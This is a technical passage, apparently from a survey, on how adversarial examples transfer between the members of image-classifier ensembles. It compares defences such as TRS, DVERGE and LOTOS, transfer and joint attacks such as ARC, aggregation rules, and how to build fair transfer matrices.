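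An example with invented numbers shows how little the gradient directions change the bound. If the average losses add up to 0.1, with ℓ_min = 4, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.25, the bound is 5.7% for identical gradient directions and 4.9% for orthogonal ones. Halving B while keeping the directions identical lowers the bound to 3.6%, so in this example shorter gradients help more than different directions.

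The assumptions are hard to meet in practice. In the orthogonal case, the denominator stays positive only if neither member gives the attacker's label a probability above about 14% on any input. Most image classifiers also use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and make the gradient jump, so no finite β describes them exactly. The theorems are best read as showing which properties affect transfer and whether they increase or decrease it.

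### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

A gradient describes how the loss changes near one input, so it only approximates the effect of an attack, which moves away from that input. If two members' loss gradients are orthogonal, a step along one gradient leaves the other member's loss unchanged to first order. Curvature can still raise that loss by up to βε²/2, where β bounds the curvature and ε is the attack budget, so doubling the budget quadruples this limit.

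*TRS* gives a more extreme case, in which two decision boundaries lie arbitrarily close together but are orthogonal almost everywhere. For example, two zigzag lines can follow the same course, with one rising at 45 degrees wherever the other falls at 45 degrees. Their slopes are at right angles, yet any perturbation large enough to cross the narrow band between them crosses both. Smooth boundaries could not stay so close while pointing in such different directions.

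TRS training therefore has two penalties. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between each pair of members' gradients, which is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal. GAL uses the plain cosine, which is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, so that a change that raises one member's loss lowers the other's. For the second penalty, training searches near each image for the point where the members' gradients are longest and penalizes their length there. This is meant to make the loss smooth over a wider region than penalizing gradient length only at the image would.

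The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the attacker uses the whole ensemble's gradients. "Cosine only" drops the second penalty, and "cosine and local gradient length" applies it only at the training image.

| Training method | Single step, 0.02 | 50-step PGD, 0.01 | 50-step PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Cosine only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine and local gradient length | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
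| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine-only ensemble got more than half of the images right under a single-step attack, but none under PGD with half the budget, so the cosine penalty did not make it robust. Its gradients evidently predicted the loss poorly even a short distance away, as happens in single-step adversarial training. The result doesn't directly measure transfer between the members, because the attack targeted the whole ensemble and didn't have to transfer from one member to another.

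Most of the gain came from the smoothness penalty. At a budget of 0.02, an ensemble trained with that penalty alone was 13.8% accurate under PGD, compared with 15.1% for one trained with both penalties. On MNIST at 0.15, the accuracies were 80.7% and 85.1%, while the cosine penalty alone again gave 0%. Shorter gradients make each member harder to fool, so TRS's advantage is only partial evidence that its members have different weaknesses.

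*TRS* also reports transfer matrices for PGD attacks at ε = 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 on MNIST. Only the DVERGE and TRS ensembles had low transfer between members. The paper attributes GAL's high transfer to its lack of a smoothness penalty, though GAL's loose penalty on the worst pair, described earlier, could also have contributed. The paper's text places the source members in the rows, but the caption places them in the columns, so readers can't tell the direction of any asymmetry.

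TRS is slower to train than DVERGE or GAL. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 1,292 seconds with TRS, 350 with DVERGE and 139 with GAL. TRS was also less accurate than DVERGE on unaltered images, at 86.7% compared with 91.9%.

### Gradient cosine as a substitute for the matrix

Measuring the cosine directly takes far less computation than building a matrix. With three members and 1,000 images, it takes 3,000 gradient computations, one for each member on each image, while the PGD settings given earlier take 750,000. This makes it tempting to compute the average cosine for each pair and skip the attacks.

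If two members' gradients point in nearly the same direction on most images (a high cosine), a perturbation that harms one will probably harm the other, and there is little need to run an attack to confirm that the pair is a poor combination. A low cosine is much less informative. The cosine does not depend on the length of the tested member's gradient, and it is a single number for a pair whose two transfer rates may differ widely. It can also be low because the gradients are masked or noisy.

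The cosine similarity between members' gradients is least reliable as a guide to transfer when the members were trained to reduce it. Among ordinarily trained networks, it may track transfer rates fairly well, because shared features affect both. Training the networks to reduce it removes this relationship, since their gradients can come to differ at the training images without any change in their decision boundaries. GAL and the cosine-only version of TRS are both examples of this problem.

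Sampling gradients at several points helps, especially along a PGD path, where the attack uses them. For an ℓ∞ attack, weighted sign agreement matches the attack more closely than cosine similarity does. Either measure still needs checking against measured transfer rates for a few pairs, and is then most useful for choosing which pairs to attack first in a large ensemble.

### Limiting each member's sensitivity

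The upper bound in *TRS* favours short gradients, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that making members less sensitive to input changes can increase transfer between them. They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, holding every layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input, to a chosen value. The product of these norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far its output can move for a given change in its input. As they lowered the chosen value, each member became more robust on its own, but the conditional transfer rate between members rose.

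They plotted these transfer rates without listing the values. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) gives CIFAR-10 figures for the individual networks. Accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 22.2% to 24.5% when the limit was 1. It reached 41.4% when the network also had no batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signal and partly undo the limit. Accuracy on unaltered images was 94.8% for the ordinary network and 92.1% for this last version.

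The next table shows what combining such networks added. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested each ensemble on PGD examples made against separately trained models.

| Accuracy under outside attack | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Layers limited to 1 | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Layers limited to 1, with LOTOS | not reported | 32.2% | 45.1% |

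Limiting the layers raised a single network's accuracy by ten percentage points, but combining nine such networks added only 1.3 more. Combining ordinary networks added just as little, so this table alone does not show that the limit made the members more alike.

The researchers' theoretical argument doesn't show that a small Lipschitz constant makes attacks transfer. If each member's loss is L-Lipschitz, perturbations of size at most ε can widen the gap between two members' average losses by at most 2Lε. A small L therefore forces the members to respond similarly, but the same inequality holds if the attack harms neither of them. The researchers present the link to transfer as a conjecture that their experiments support.

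The finding is compatible with the upper bound in *TRS* because the two papers measure different rates. If limiting the layers cut the self-attack rate from 90% to 50% and raised the conditional transfer rate from 60% to 80%, joint success would still fall from 54% to 40%. Harder inputs may also explain part of the rise in the conditional rate, as in the earlier example of a robust source.

Tests that change the outside source model give better evidence because they count every example, not just the ones that fooled the source. Examples made against networks with limited layers were the most effective. They reduced the accuracy of the ensemble with layers limited to 1 to between 12.9% and 19.8%, compared with 39.0% for examples made against ordinary networks. They reduced the ordinary ensemble's accuracy to between 13.1% and 15.7%, compared with 19.3%. Networks with limited layers therefore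 seem to produce more transferable examples, and much of the robustness they show against ordinary sources disappears when the attacker uses a source like them.

The researchers' remedy, LOTOS, finds the input direction that each layer of one member stretches most and penalises the other members' matching layers if they respond strongly to it. Using random directions instead reduced transfer only slightly. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked about as well as applying it to all the convolutional layers, so the members can have different architectures. The members are individually slightly less robust than those that only have limited layers, but the nine-member ensemble in the table gained far more from diversity. Combining LOTOS with TRS raised accuracy under outside attack from 30.8% to 41.5%. Limiting the layers accounted for about half of that gain.

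### How the attack changes the rate

An attack can fit its source model too closely to transfer well. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, nearly all the attacks fool the source on almost every image, yet they transfer at very different rates. The adversarial examples in this table were made on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the rates include images the target model would misclassify without an attack.

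| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| Momentum and random resizing (DIM) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Momentum and nearby gradients (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 31.9% |
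| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| Transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the source and lowered it on every other model shown. The usual explanation is that the ten-step attack overfits to small details of the source's loss surface that other networks lack. Perturbation size probably contributes too. A single step moves every pixel value by the full 16 levels, while ten steps of 1.6 levels leave a value short of the limit whenever its gradient changes sign. Papers that compare attacks should therefore report the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations, even if the budget is ℓ∞.

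Momentum builds up gradient directions that recur, while those that appear at only one point fade. DIM computes gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image, which favours perturbations that don't depend on exact pixel positions. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using others sampled nearby. MEF searches for a region where the loss stays high in every direction. Another member's loss surface differs slightly from the source's, so an example at a narrow peak of the source's loss may have low loss on the other member, while one in a broad region of high loss is more likely to remain harmful.

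These attacks often need several gradients per step, so they use more computation than plain PGD. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks transferred less well than VMI-FGSM, and they blame comparisons against weak baselines.

The off-diagonal entries of the matrix can be far too low even when the diagonal is reliable. The convergence check used for the diagonal doesn't detect this, because extra PGD steps may leave transfer unchanged or reduce it.

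Targeted attacks vary just as widely in how well they transfer. In the same benchmark, one targeted attack made ResNet-50 give the chosen label every time but VGG-16 only 6.2% of the time. Another, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step, also succeeded every time on ResNet-50, and it succeeded 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. The very low targeted success rates in older studies are therefore partly due to the attacks available then.

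Some patterns hold across all 46 attacks in the benchmark's tables, of which 27 are gradient-based and 19 transform the input. VGG-16 always had the highest error rate of the seven other ordinarily trained models, and ViT always had the lowest. The gap between them ranged from 8 percentage points for OPS to 64 for RAP, another attack that looks for flat regions, and the order of the models in between sometimes changed. A single attack can therefore show fairly well which models have the highest and lowest error rates in a row, but it doesn't give reliable values for those rates. VGG-16 may rank highest partly because the benchmark doesn't exclude mistakes the model makes without an attack.

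*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes transfer more to the models than to the attack. It tested attacks that optimise one example on several substitute models at once, using 16 scenarios on two datasets. The substitutes were either similar to the target or from different families. Attacks succeeded often with similar substitutes and much less often with dissimilar ones. With dissimilar substitutes, the more elaborate methods did worse than simply averaging over the models.

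This is consistent with the benchmark above, because Brau and colleagues compared ways of combining substitute models, while the large gains in the table came from changing how the attack computes gradients on a single source. For an ensemble whose members share an architecture and training set, their result suggests that even simple attacks will transfer well unless training has made the members diverge. A weak attack is most likely to give a falsely reassuring matrix when the ensemble mixes architectures, as the ViT column shows.

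### Choosing attacks and budgets for a fair matrix

A fair transfer matrix needs at least two attacks per source. Plain PGD keeps the results comparable with earlier papers, and an attack designed for transfer shows how much transfer PGD missed. Researchers should choose and tune the second attack on models outside the ensemble, then use the same settings for every source. Otherwise they could accidentally tune it well for a rival ensemble and badly for their own.

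Each attack should have its own matrix. Counting an input as a failure if any attack succeeds gives a better estimate of the tested member's vulnerability, but this failure rate rises with the number of attacks tried, so it is only comparable between ensembles tested with the same attacks.

A single budget is not enough either. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that rankings at one budget are unstable because the models' robustness curves can cross. The outside attacks in *TRS*, where the attacker had 18 versions of each CIFAR-10 image, include an example. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy.

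| Training method | Unaltered | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 88.3% | 74.6% | 58.9% | 39.1% | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 83.3% | 69.0% | 49.8% | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 45.5% | 26.7% |

DVERGE is slightly ahead of TRS at a budget of 0.01 but well behind from 0.02 onwards. On MNIST, the two are almost level at a budget of 0.3, with 94.2% for DVERGE and 95.5% for TRS, but at 0.4 DVERGE scores 20.2% and TRS scores 86.4%.

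Transfer rates also need to be measured at several attack budgets. For an ℓ∞ attack, budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255 cover the range that most studies use. The attack has to be rerun at each budget with its step size scaled to match, because shrinking an example made at 16/255 doesn't give the best example at 4/255. Including results for random noise at every budget shows where general damage to the image begins to affect the rates.

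Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation can trace a whole self-attack curve in one run, but they are poorly suited to measuring the off-diagonal entries. They stop as soon as the example crosses the source's decision boundary, and another member's boundary may lie slightly farther away. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in their digit experiments, where enlarging the distortions by about half restored much of the transfer.

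Measuring attacks at a full set of budgets can separate a tested member's robustness from its similarity to the source. Suppose direct attacks fool member 2 on half of the images at a budget of 1/255, and examples made against member 1 fool it at the same rate at 6/255. After a new training method, these budgets rise to 3/255 and 9/255, so the transferred attack needs three times the budget of the direct one instead of six. By the first-order estimate, the members' gradients have become more aligned, and the transfer rate at 8/255 has fallen from above 50% to below it because member 2 is harder to fool. A matrix measured only at 8/255 would show that fall as an improvement in diversity.

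The sweep need not require more computation than the original test. One restart at each of five budgets takes as many gradient computations as five restarts at one budget, and it is usually more informative for comparing members.

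## Why low transfer does not guarantee a robust ensemble

Even a matrix built with several attacks and budgets tests only perturbations made to fool one member at a time. For an input x, let S₁(x) be the set of perturbations within the budget that make member 1 wrong, and S₂(x) the same set for member 2. An attack on member 1 picks one perturbation from S₁(x), and the transfer rate measures how often that perturbation is also in S₂(x). An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can instead search for any perturbation that lies in both sets. If the attack on member 1 picks a perturbation outside the overlap, it counts as a failed transfer in the matrix, even if many shared perturbations exist.

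The measured transfer rate depends heavily on the attack. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) measured transfer between ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. On CIFAR-10, 89.9% of the PGD examples that fooled one network at a budget of 8/255 also fooled another. For the standard Carlini-Wagner attack, the figure was 3.9%. The networks were the same, but the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were about an eighth as large in the ℓ2 norm, and the resulting examples lay just inside the set of inputs that fool the source network.

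A joint attack searches directly for inputs that fool several members at once, for example by running PGD on the sum of their losses. Its results can differ greatly from those of a transfer test. Adversarial examples rarely transferred between the members of the DVERGE ensemble, but the ensemble was only 2.2% accurate under a joint attack.

### Why pairwise rates can't be multiplied

Suppose examples made against member 1 always fool it and have a 5% transfer rate to each of members 2 and 3. If transfers to members 2 and 3 were independent, 0.25% of the examples would fool all three members. But some images are easier to attack than others, so the failures are correlated. Suppose 10% of the images are easy, with an independent 50% chance of transfer to each member, and nothing transfers on the rest. Both transfer rates are still 5%, but all three members fail together on 2.5% of the images,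 ten times the rate under independence.

The product would be misleading even if the failures were independent, because an attacker can try more than once. If each new perturbation of an image had an independent 0.25% chance of fooling all three members, an attacker who could check the result would succeed within 1,000 attempts on about 92% of the images. PGD needs far fewer attempts because it follows the members' gradients instead of guessing.

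Recent theoretical work on voting still relies on independence. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that perform about equally well on the same data. One of its theorems shows that if an attack fools the models independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. This is a reasonable approximation when the attacker targets one model and the others differ from it. A joint attack chooses perturbations because they fool several models at once, so it creates the very dependence that the theorem rules out. (The paper has a separate theorem for dependent failures.)

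*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar independence assumption for committees of language models that judge other models' outputs. It also proves a result that holds against joint attacks. If a majority of the members give the same correct verdict for every allowed change to the input, no allowed change can alter the outcome of the vote. This condition depends on each member's own robustness, not on transfer.

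If each member is robust in this sense on a share ρ of inputs, independently of the others, a vote of three is robust on at least 3ρ² − 2ρ³ of them. This lower bound is 64.8% for ρ = 60% and 42.5% for ρ = 45%, and it improves on a single member only when ρ is above one half. For ordinary networks at the usual budgets, ρ is close to zero, so the bound is also close to zero, whatever the transfer rates are.

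### Two linear examples

When the members are linear, one can calculate exactly how large a perturbation a joint attack needs. Let a member's score be w·x + b, with a positive score meaning a correct answer. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) uses a standard formula for the smallest perturbation that brings this score to zero. Its size is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights in the ℓ∞ norm, and by the length of w in the ℓ2 norm.

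Suppose an image has 2,000 pixel values. A "left" member reads only the first 1,000, and a "right" member reads only the rest. Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, so each member's absolute weights add up to 10. Both members have a score of 0.2, so each fails once the ℓ∞ budget exceeds 0.2/10 = 0.02.

At a budget of 0.03, a gradient-sign attack on the left member lowers its score by 0.3, to −0.1. The left member's gradient is zero on the pixels that the right member uses, so the attack doesn't change those pixels and the right member's score stays at 0.2. The transfer rate is 0% in both directions. PGD's random start would add noise to the right member's pixels, but this typically shifts the right member's score by only about 0.005.

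A joint attacker makes both changes at once. The ℓ∞ norm limits each value separately, so changing twice as many values does not increase the perturbation's norm, and both members fail at the same budget as either one alone. The same would be true of ten members reading ten separate regions. Diversity gives no protection against this attacker, although it fully protects the right member from an attacker who has only the left one.

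**Orthogonal weights, ℓ2 budget.** Now take K members whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, each at a distance m from its decision boundary. Moving the image along one member's weights leaves the other scores unchanged, so transfer is again 0%. To fool all K members, a perturbation has to cover at least m in each of K perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, its length is at least

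√(m² + m² + … + m²) = m√K,

and the perturbation −m(w₁ + … + w_K) achieves exactly that.

Diversity helps, but the returns diminish quickly. Four members double the perturbation the attacker needs, and it takes 100 to multiply it by ten. If each member can be fooled with a tenth of the perturbation budget, as an ordinary network may be, the defender needs about 100 perfectly orthogonal members before fooling them all requires the whole budget.

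The difference between the two results comes only partly from the norm. Two members could both read every pixel, one with weights of +0.01 throughout and the other with +0.01 on half of the pixels and −0.01 on the other half. Their gradients are orthogonal and gradient-sign attacks don't transfer, just as when the members read separate pixels. But where the signs differ, any change that pushes one member toward an error pushes the other away from one, so fooling both takes twice the ℓ∞ budget. A transfer matrix with zeros off the diagonal can therefore occur both when a joint attack needs no more budget than a single attack and when it needs twice as much.

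### How the aggregation rule changes the attack

An attacker doesn't always have to fool every member. With nine orthogonal members and an ℓ2 budget, changing a majority vote means fooling five members, which takes a perturbation of length m√5, or about 2.24m. If the ensemble averages the raw scores instead, the attacker needs 3m, the same as for fooling all nine. If the ensemble picks one member at random, a perturbation of length m causes a wrong answer one time in nine, and one of length 2m fools four members and succeeds 44% of the time.

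With more than two classes, the fooled members usually also have to agree on a wrong label, and a joint attack can achieve this by targeting the same label for all of them. The attack may not even have to model the vote. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-evaluated EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. The attackers averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. They noted that this was a poor match for the vote, since fooling two of the three would have been enough. Accuracy still fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% at a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large.

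When the ensemble combines probabilities, a fooled member's confidence matters too. The maximum rule is an extreme case because it gives each class the highest probability that any member assigns it. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) compares this rule with averaging for ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies on unaltered images and under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

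| Training method | Unaltered, averaging | Unaltered, maximum | Attacked, averaging | Attacked, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 80.9% | 80.7% | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| ADP | 82.1% | 80.1% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 84.9% | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| TRS | 83.2% | 82.7% | 9.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracies above 35% at this budget suggest that most of these ensembles also used adversarial training. GAL does slightly better than ADP with averaging but far worse with the maximum rule, though the two rules hardly differ on unaltered images. A table of transfer between members would not have predicted that reversal, because it doesn't include the rule for combining their outputs. CrossMax, the aggregation rule of a defence built from one network's layers, is meant to prevent a single member from dominating in this way.

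### Picking a member at random

Random choice is attractive because the ensemble runs only one network per input, so extra members add no computation at prediction time. But low transfer helps least under this rule. If a row of the matrix is 100%, 5% and 5%, a majority vote can be wrong on at most 10% of that row's adversarial examples. An ensemble that picks each member a third of the time is wrong on (100 + 5 + 5)/3 = 36.7% of them, even if the attacker hasn't optimised against the members jointly.

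Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three publicly available DVERGE networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each network was about 87% accurate on examples made against the others and 0% accurate on examples made against itself. If the ensemble picks a member at random, its accuracy under an attack on one member would therefore be about (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58%. PGD on the average of the members' losses reduced accuracy to 43.36%, and a new attack called ARC reduced it to 14.88%. On average, about 1.3 of the three networks misclassified an image perturbed by a single-member attack, and about 2.6 misclassified one perturbed by ARC.

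PGD on the average loss does so much worse because it maximizes the average loss rather than the number of fooled members. With two of the orthogonal linear members and an ℓ2 budget of 1.2m, an attack aimed at one member fools it, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. PGD on the average loss, started from the unaltered image, moves exactly midway between the two members' directions. It covers only 1.2m/√2 ≈ 0.85m along each and fools neither member. The test would measure 100% robust accuracy when the true figure is 50%.

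ARC counts fooled members instead. It works as follows:

1. Take the members in order of how likely the ensemble is to pick them.
2. Treat the member as linear around the current image, and find its nearest decision boundary.
3. Add a push towards that boundary to the step built so far, strong enough to carry the image across if the boundary is within reach.
4. Keep the push only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's expected accuracy, then go on to the next member.
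5. After the last member, bring the image back within the budget and start again.

For linear members that all classify the image correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them if any exists, but it may not find the one that fools the most. PGD on the average loss can fail to find a perturbation that fools any member, even when one exists.

A defence designed for ensembles that choose one network at random failed the same test. Boosted adversarial training (BAT) trains one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made against the first. The second network resists those examples very well but has no resistance to examples made against itself, and the ensemble picks the first network about 90% of the time. With ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the BAT ensemble was 61.1% accurate under PGD on the average loss and 40.7% accurate under ARC. The adversarially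 trained network alone was 45.7% accurate under PGD, so adding the second network weakened the defence.

Adding ten random restarts to the attack didn't expose the problem. The ensemble's measured accuracy was 63.0%, slightly higher than without them. Each restart was another chance to find a higher average loss, which could mean fooling fewer members. The attack would have passed the usual check, which is to double the computation and see whether accuracy falls.

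A later theorem sets out exactly when random choice between two members helps. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each member. Let p be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but has no single perturbation that fools both. Picking the members with equal probability beats always using the better one if and only if p > |η₁ − η₂|. The attacker's success rate is then

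(η₁ + η₂ − p)/2.

If the attacker can fool each member on every input, the success rate can't fall below 50%, and it equals 50% only if p is 100%. The transfer rates don't determine p. For the two linear members that read separate pixels, transfer is 0% and p is also 0%, so choosing a member at random doesn't lower the success rate. For two orthogonal members with an ℓ2 budget between m and 1.41m, transfer is also 0%, but p is 100%.

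The theorem also explains why BAT was a poor design. Its second network fails on every input, so η₂ is 100%, and the large difference between η₁ and η₂ makes the condition very hard to meet.

### Joint attacks can also be too weak

Attacks on averaged and majority-vote ensembles often suffer from what Ravikumar and colleagues call gradient domination, in which one member's gradient is so much larger than the others' that it almost entirely determines the attack's direction. Cross-entropy encourages this because its gradient is tiny for a member that is still confident in the correct class and large for one that the attack has already fooled. The next step then mostly increases the fooled member's loss, even though this may no longer change a vote. Ravikumar and colleagues address this with the average gradient direction attack, which combines the directions of the members' gradients so that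 a large gradient doesn't outweigh a small one.

High accuracy under one joint attack is only provisional evidence of robustness, because a different attack might succeed. A certified guarantee like CEAR's doesn't depend on which attack is tested. Sadig and colleagues classify many noisy copies of an input and calculate a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most common answer. If the bound is above one half, the method returns that answer and a radius around the input within which the answer can't change. Otherwise the ensemble abstains.

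### A more robust ensemble with more transfer

The clearest measured case in which transfer and robustness point in opposite directions comes from Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*. For an ensemble of two, they divide adversarial inputs into four sets:

- S₁₁: both members are right.
- S₁₀: only member 1 is right.
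- S₀₁: only member 2 is right.
- S₀₀: both members are wrong.

An ensemble that averages its two members' outputs is always right on S₁₁, where both members are right. On S₁₀ and S₀₁, where only one is right, the more confident member determines the ensemble's prediction. On S₀₀, where both are wrong, the ensemble is nearly always wrong too, but if the members predict different wrong classes, their averaged output can still be highest for the correct class.

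Their training method, CCE-RM, is designed to move inputs out of S₀₀ and towards S₁₁. Each member trains on adversarial examples made against itself, as in ordinary adversarial training. It also trains on examples made against the other member. If it classifies one of these correctly, training reinforces the correct answer. If it misclassifies one, training makes its output more uncertain, so it is less likely to override the other member's prediction. CCE-Base trains each member only on examples made against itself.

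The comparison used two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. All three ensembles used adversarial training. The four sets come from attacking the whole ensemble, while each member's own accuracy was measured by attacking that member directly.

| Measure | ADP | CCE-Base | CCE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble accuracy under joint attack | 42.9% | 43.3% | 45.5% |
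| Member 1, attacked directly | 31.0% | 40.3% | 41.7% |
| Member 2, attacked directly | 33.1% | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| S₁₁, both right | 25.7% | 36.1% | 39.9% |
| S₁₀, only member 1 right | 11.7% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| S₀₁, only member 2 right | 13.1% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| S₀₀, both wrong | 49.5% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| T (lower means more transfer) | 59.3 | 36.1 | 33.7 |

To calculate T, the researchers take the adversarial examples made against each member, subtract that member's accuracy on them from the other member's accuracy, and add the two differences. A small T means the examples harm the other member almost as much as the one they were made against. By this measure, attacks transferred much more between CCE-RM's members than between ADP's, yet the CCE-RM ensemble was 2.6 percentage points more accurate under joint attack.

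T exaggerates the difference in transfer because it also falls when members become harder to attack directly. Adding the members' accuracies under direct attack back to T shows that their average accuracy on each other's examples was 61.7% for ADP and 58.4% for CCE-RM. Transferred examples were therefore only slightly more harmful to CCE-RM. Of the 25.6-point gap in T, 19.0 points arise because CCE-RM's members are harder to attack directly.

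Both members failed together on 49.5% of the inputs in both ensembles, so CCE-RM's lead must come from the other inputs. In ADP, exactly one member was correct on 24.8% of the inputs, and averaging the two members' predictions gave the right answer on 17.2% and the wrong one on 7.6%. In CCE-RM, exactly one member was correct on only 10.7%, so averaging could override a correct member on fewer inputs.

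ADP's diversity did help. Its ensemble was about 11 points more accurate than its average member, compared with 4 points for CCE-RM. But ADP's members were so much less accurate than CCE-RM's that the ADP ensemble was still the less accurate of the two.

The ADP column also shows that the members' errors were not independent. Under the joint attack, member 1 was wrong on 62.6% of the inputs and member 2 on 61.2%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 38% of the inputs, but both were wrong on 49.5%. Part of the excess comes from images that were already hard, since the ensemble misclassified about 24% of all inputs without any attack.

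PGD understates the difference between the two methods. Under AutoAttack, run on 1,000 images, ADP was 24.4% accurate and CCE-RM 29.9%. The researchers also tried a version of their method that strongly encourages disagreement, intended for detecting adversarial examples. It raised accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 86% but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 0.2%. Its accuracy was 26.1% under PGD but only 5.3% under a gradient-free attack, a sign that the training had masked the gradients.

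An averaged ensemble can be more robust than its members. If K orthogonal linear members all fail at an ℓ2 distance of m, their averaged ensemble can still withstand any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than m√K. Bui and colleagues' conclusion that an ensemble can't be secure against white-box attacks unless its members resist direct attacks is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it fits their measurements and the ℓ∞ example with separate pixels.

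Stronger members may even produce more transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested a large collection of image models and found that examples made against adversarially trained models transferred better than those made against ordinary ones. Transfer was strongest when both source and target were adversarially trained. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training leads different models towards the same meaningful features, so perturbing those features works on many of them. If so, choosing an ensemble for low transfer alone could favour weaker members.

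### Combining weak defences

The same question arises for defences that detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three published detectors on CIFAR-10, named here after their first authors. Gong's is a separate network trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Metzen's does the same using the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman's looks for unusual values in the classifier's last hidden layer. The combination rejects an image if any detector flags it, so an attacker has to evade all three. The table shows how often examples made to evade one detector also evaded another.

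| Measured evasion rates | Tried on Gong | Tried on Metzen | Tried on Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made against Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Made against Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Made against Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

A joint attack fooled the classifier and evaded all three detectors, even though about four in five of the examples that evaded Feinman's detector failed against each of the others (last row). The joint attack needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.18, which was still imperceptible, compared with 0.11 for fooling the undefended classifier.

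He and colleagues also attacked an ensemble of specialists on MNIST. One network chooses among all ten digits, and twenty others each handle a subset of them. To get the attacker's chosen label with full confidence, an image must fool the general network and the ten specialists whose subsets include that label. If these eleven networks behaved like orthogonal linear members, the attacker would need √11 (about 3.3) times the distortion needed to fool one. The measured increase was 81%, a factor of 1.8. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the baseline appears to come from untargeted attacks, which are easier.

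Combining two ways of simplifying an image before classification gave similarly small gains. On MNIST, evading a detector that used both reduced colour depth and smoothing took 23.3% more distortion than defeating reduced colour depth alone. On CIFAR-10, evading the combined detector took less distortion (0.601, compared with 0.945 for reduced colour depth alone), although the two tests had different success criteria.

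### The dispute over the ADP re-evaluation

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reduced an ADP ensemble's accuracy at a budget of 0.01 from the reported 48% to 0%. One reason the paper gives for doubting the designers' results is that they showed ADP outperforming an adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.02, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. This was unlikely because ADP's training only encourages the ensemble's members to make different predictions.

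Bui and colleagues object to the last stage of that attack, which starts from images that PGD has already altered by up to 0.15. They argue that this stage contributes very little, because ADP was trained against perturbations of 0.01 to 0.05 and PGD at 0.15 reduces accuracy to 0.1% by itself. They repeated that stage from starting points at 8/255 and 16/255.

The re-evaluation's stated limit was 0.01; the objection would be sound if it had counted images altered by 0.15 as successes. The attack only starts from the distant image, then moves back towards the original. Starting outside the limit is no more unfair than starting any other search with a poor guess. The objection also doesn't affect the earlier stages, in which PGD alone had brought accuracy down to 7%. And it concerns a version of ADP with adversarial training, but the re-evaluation doesn't mention adversarial training in describing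 the ensemble it attacked.

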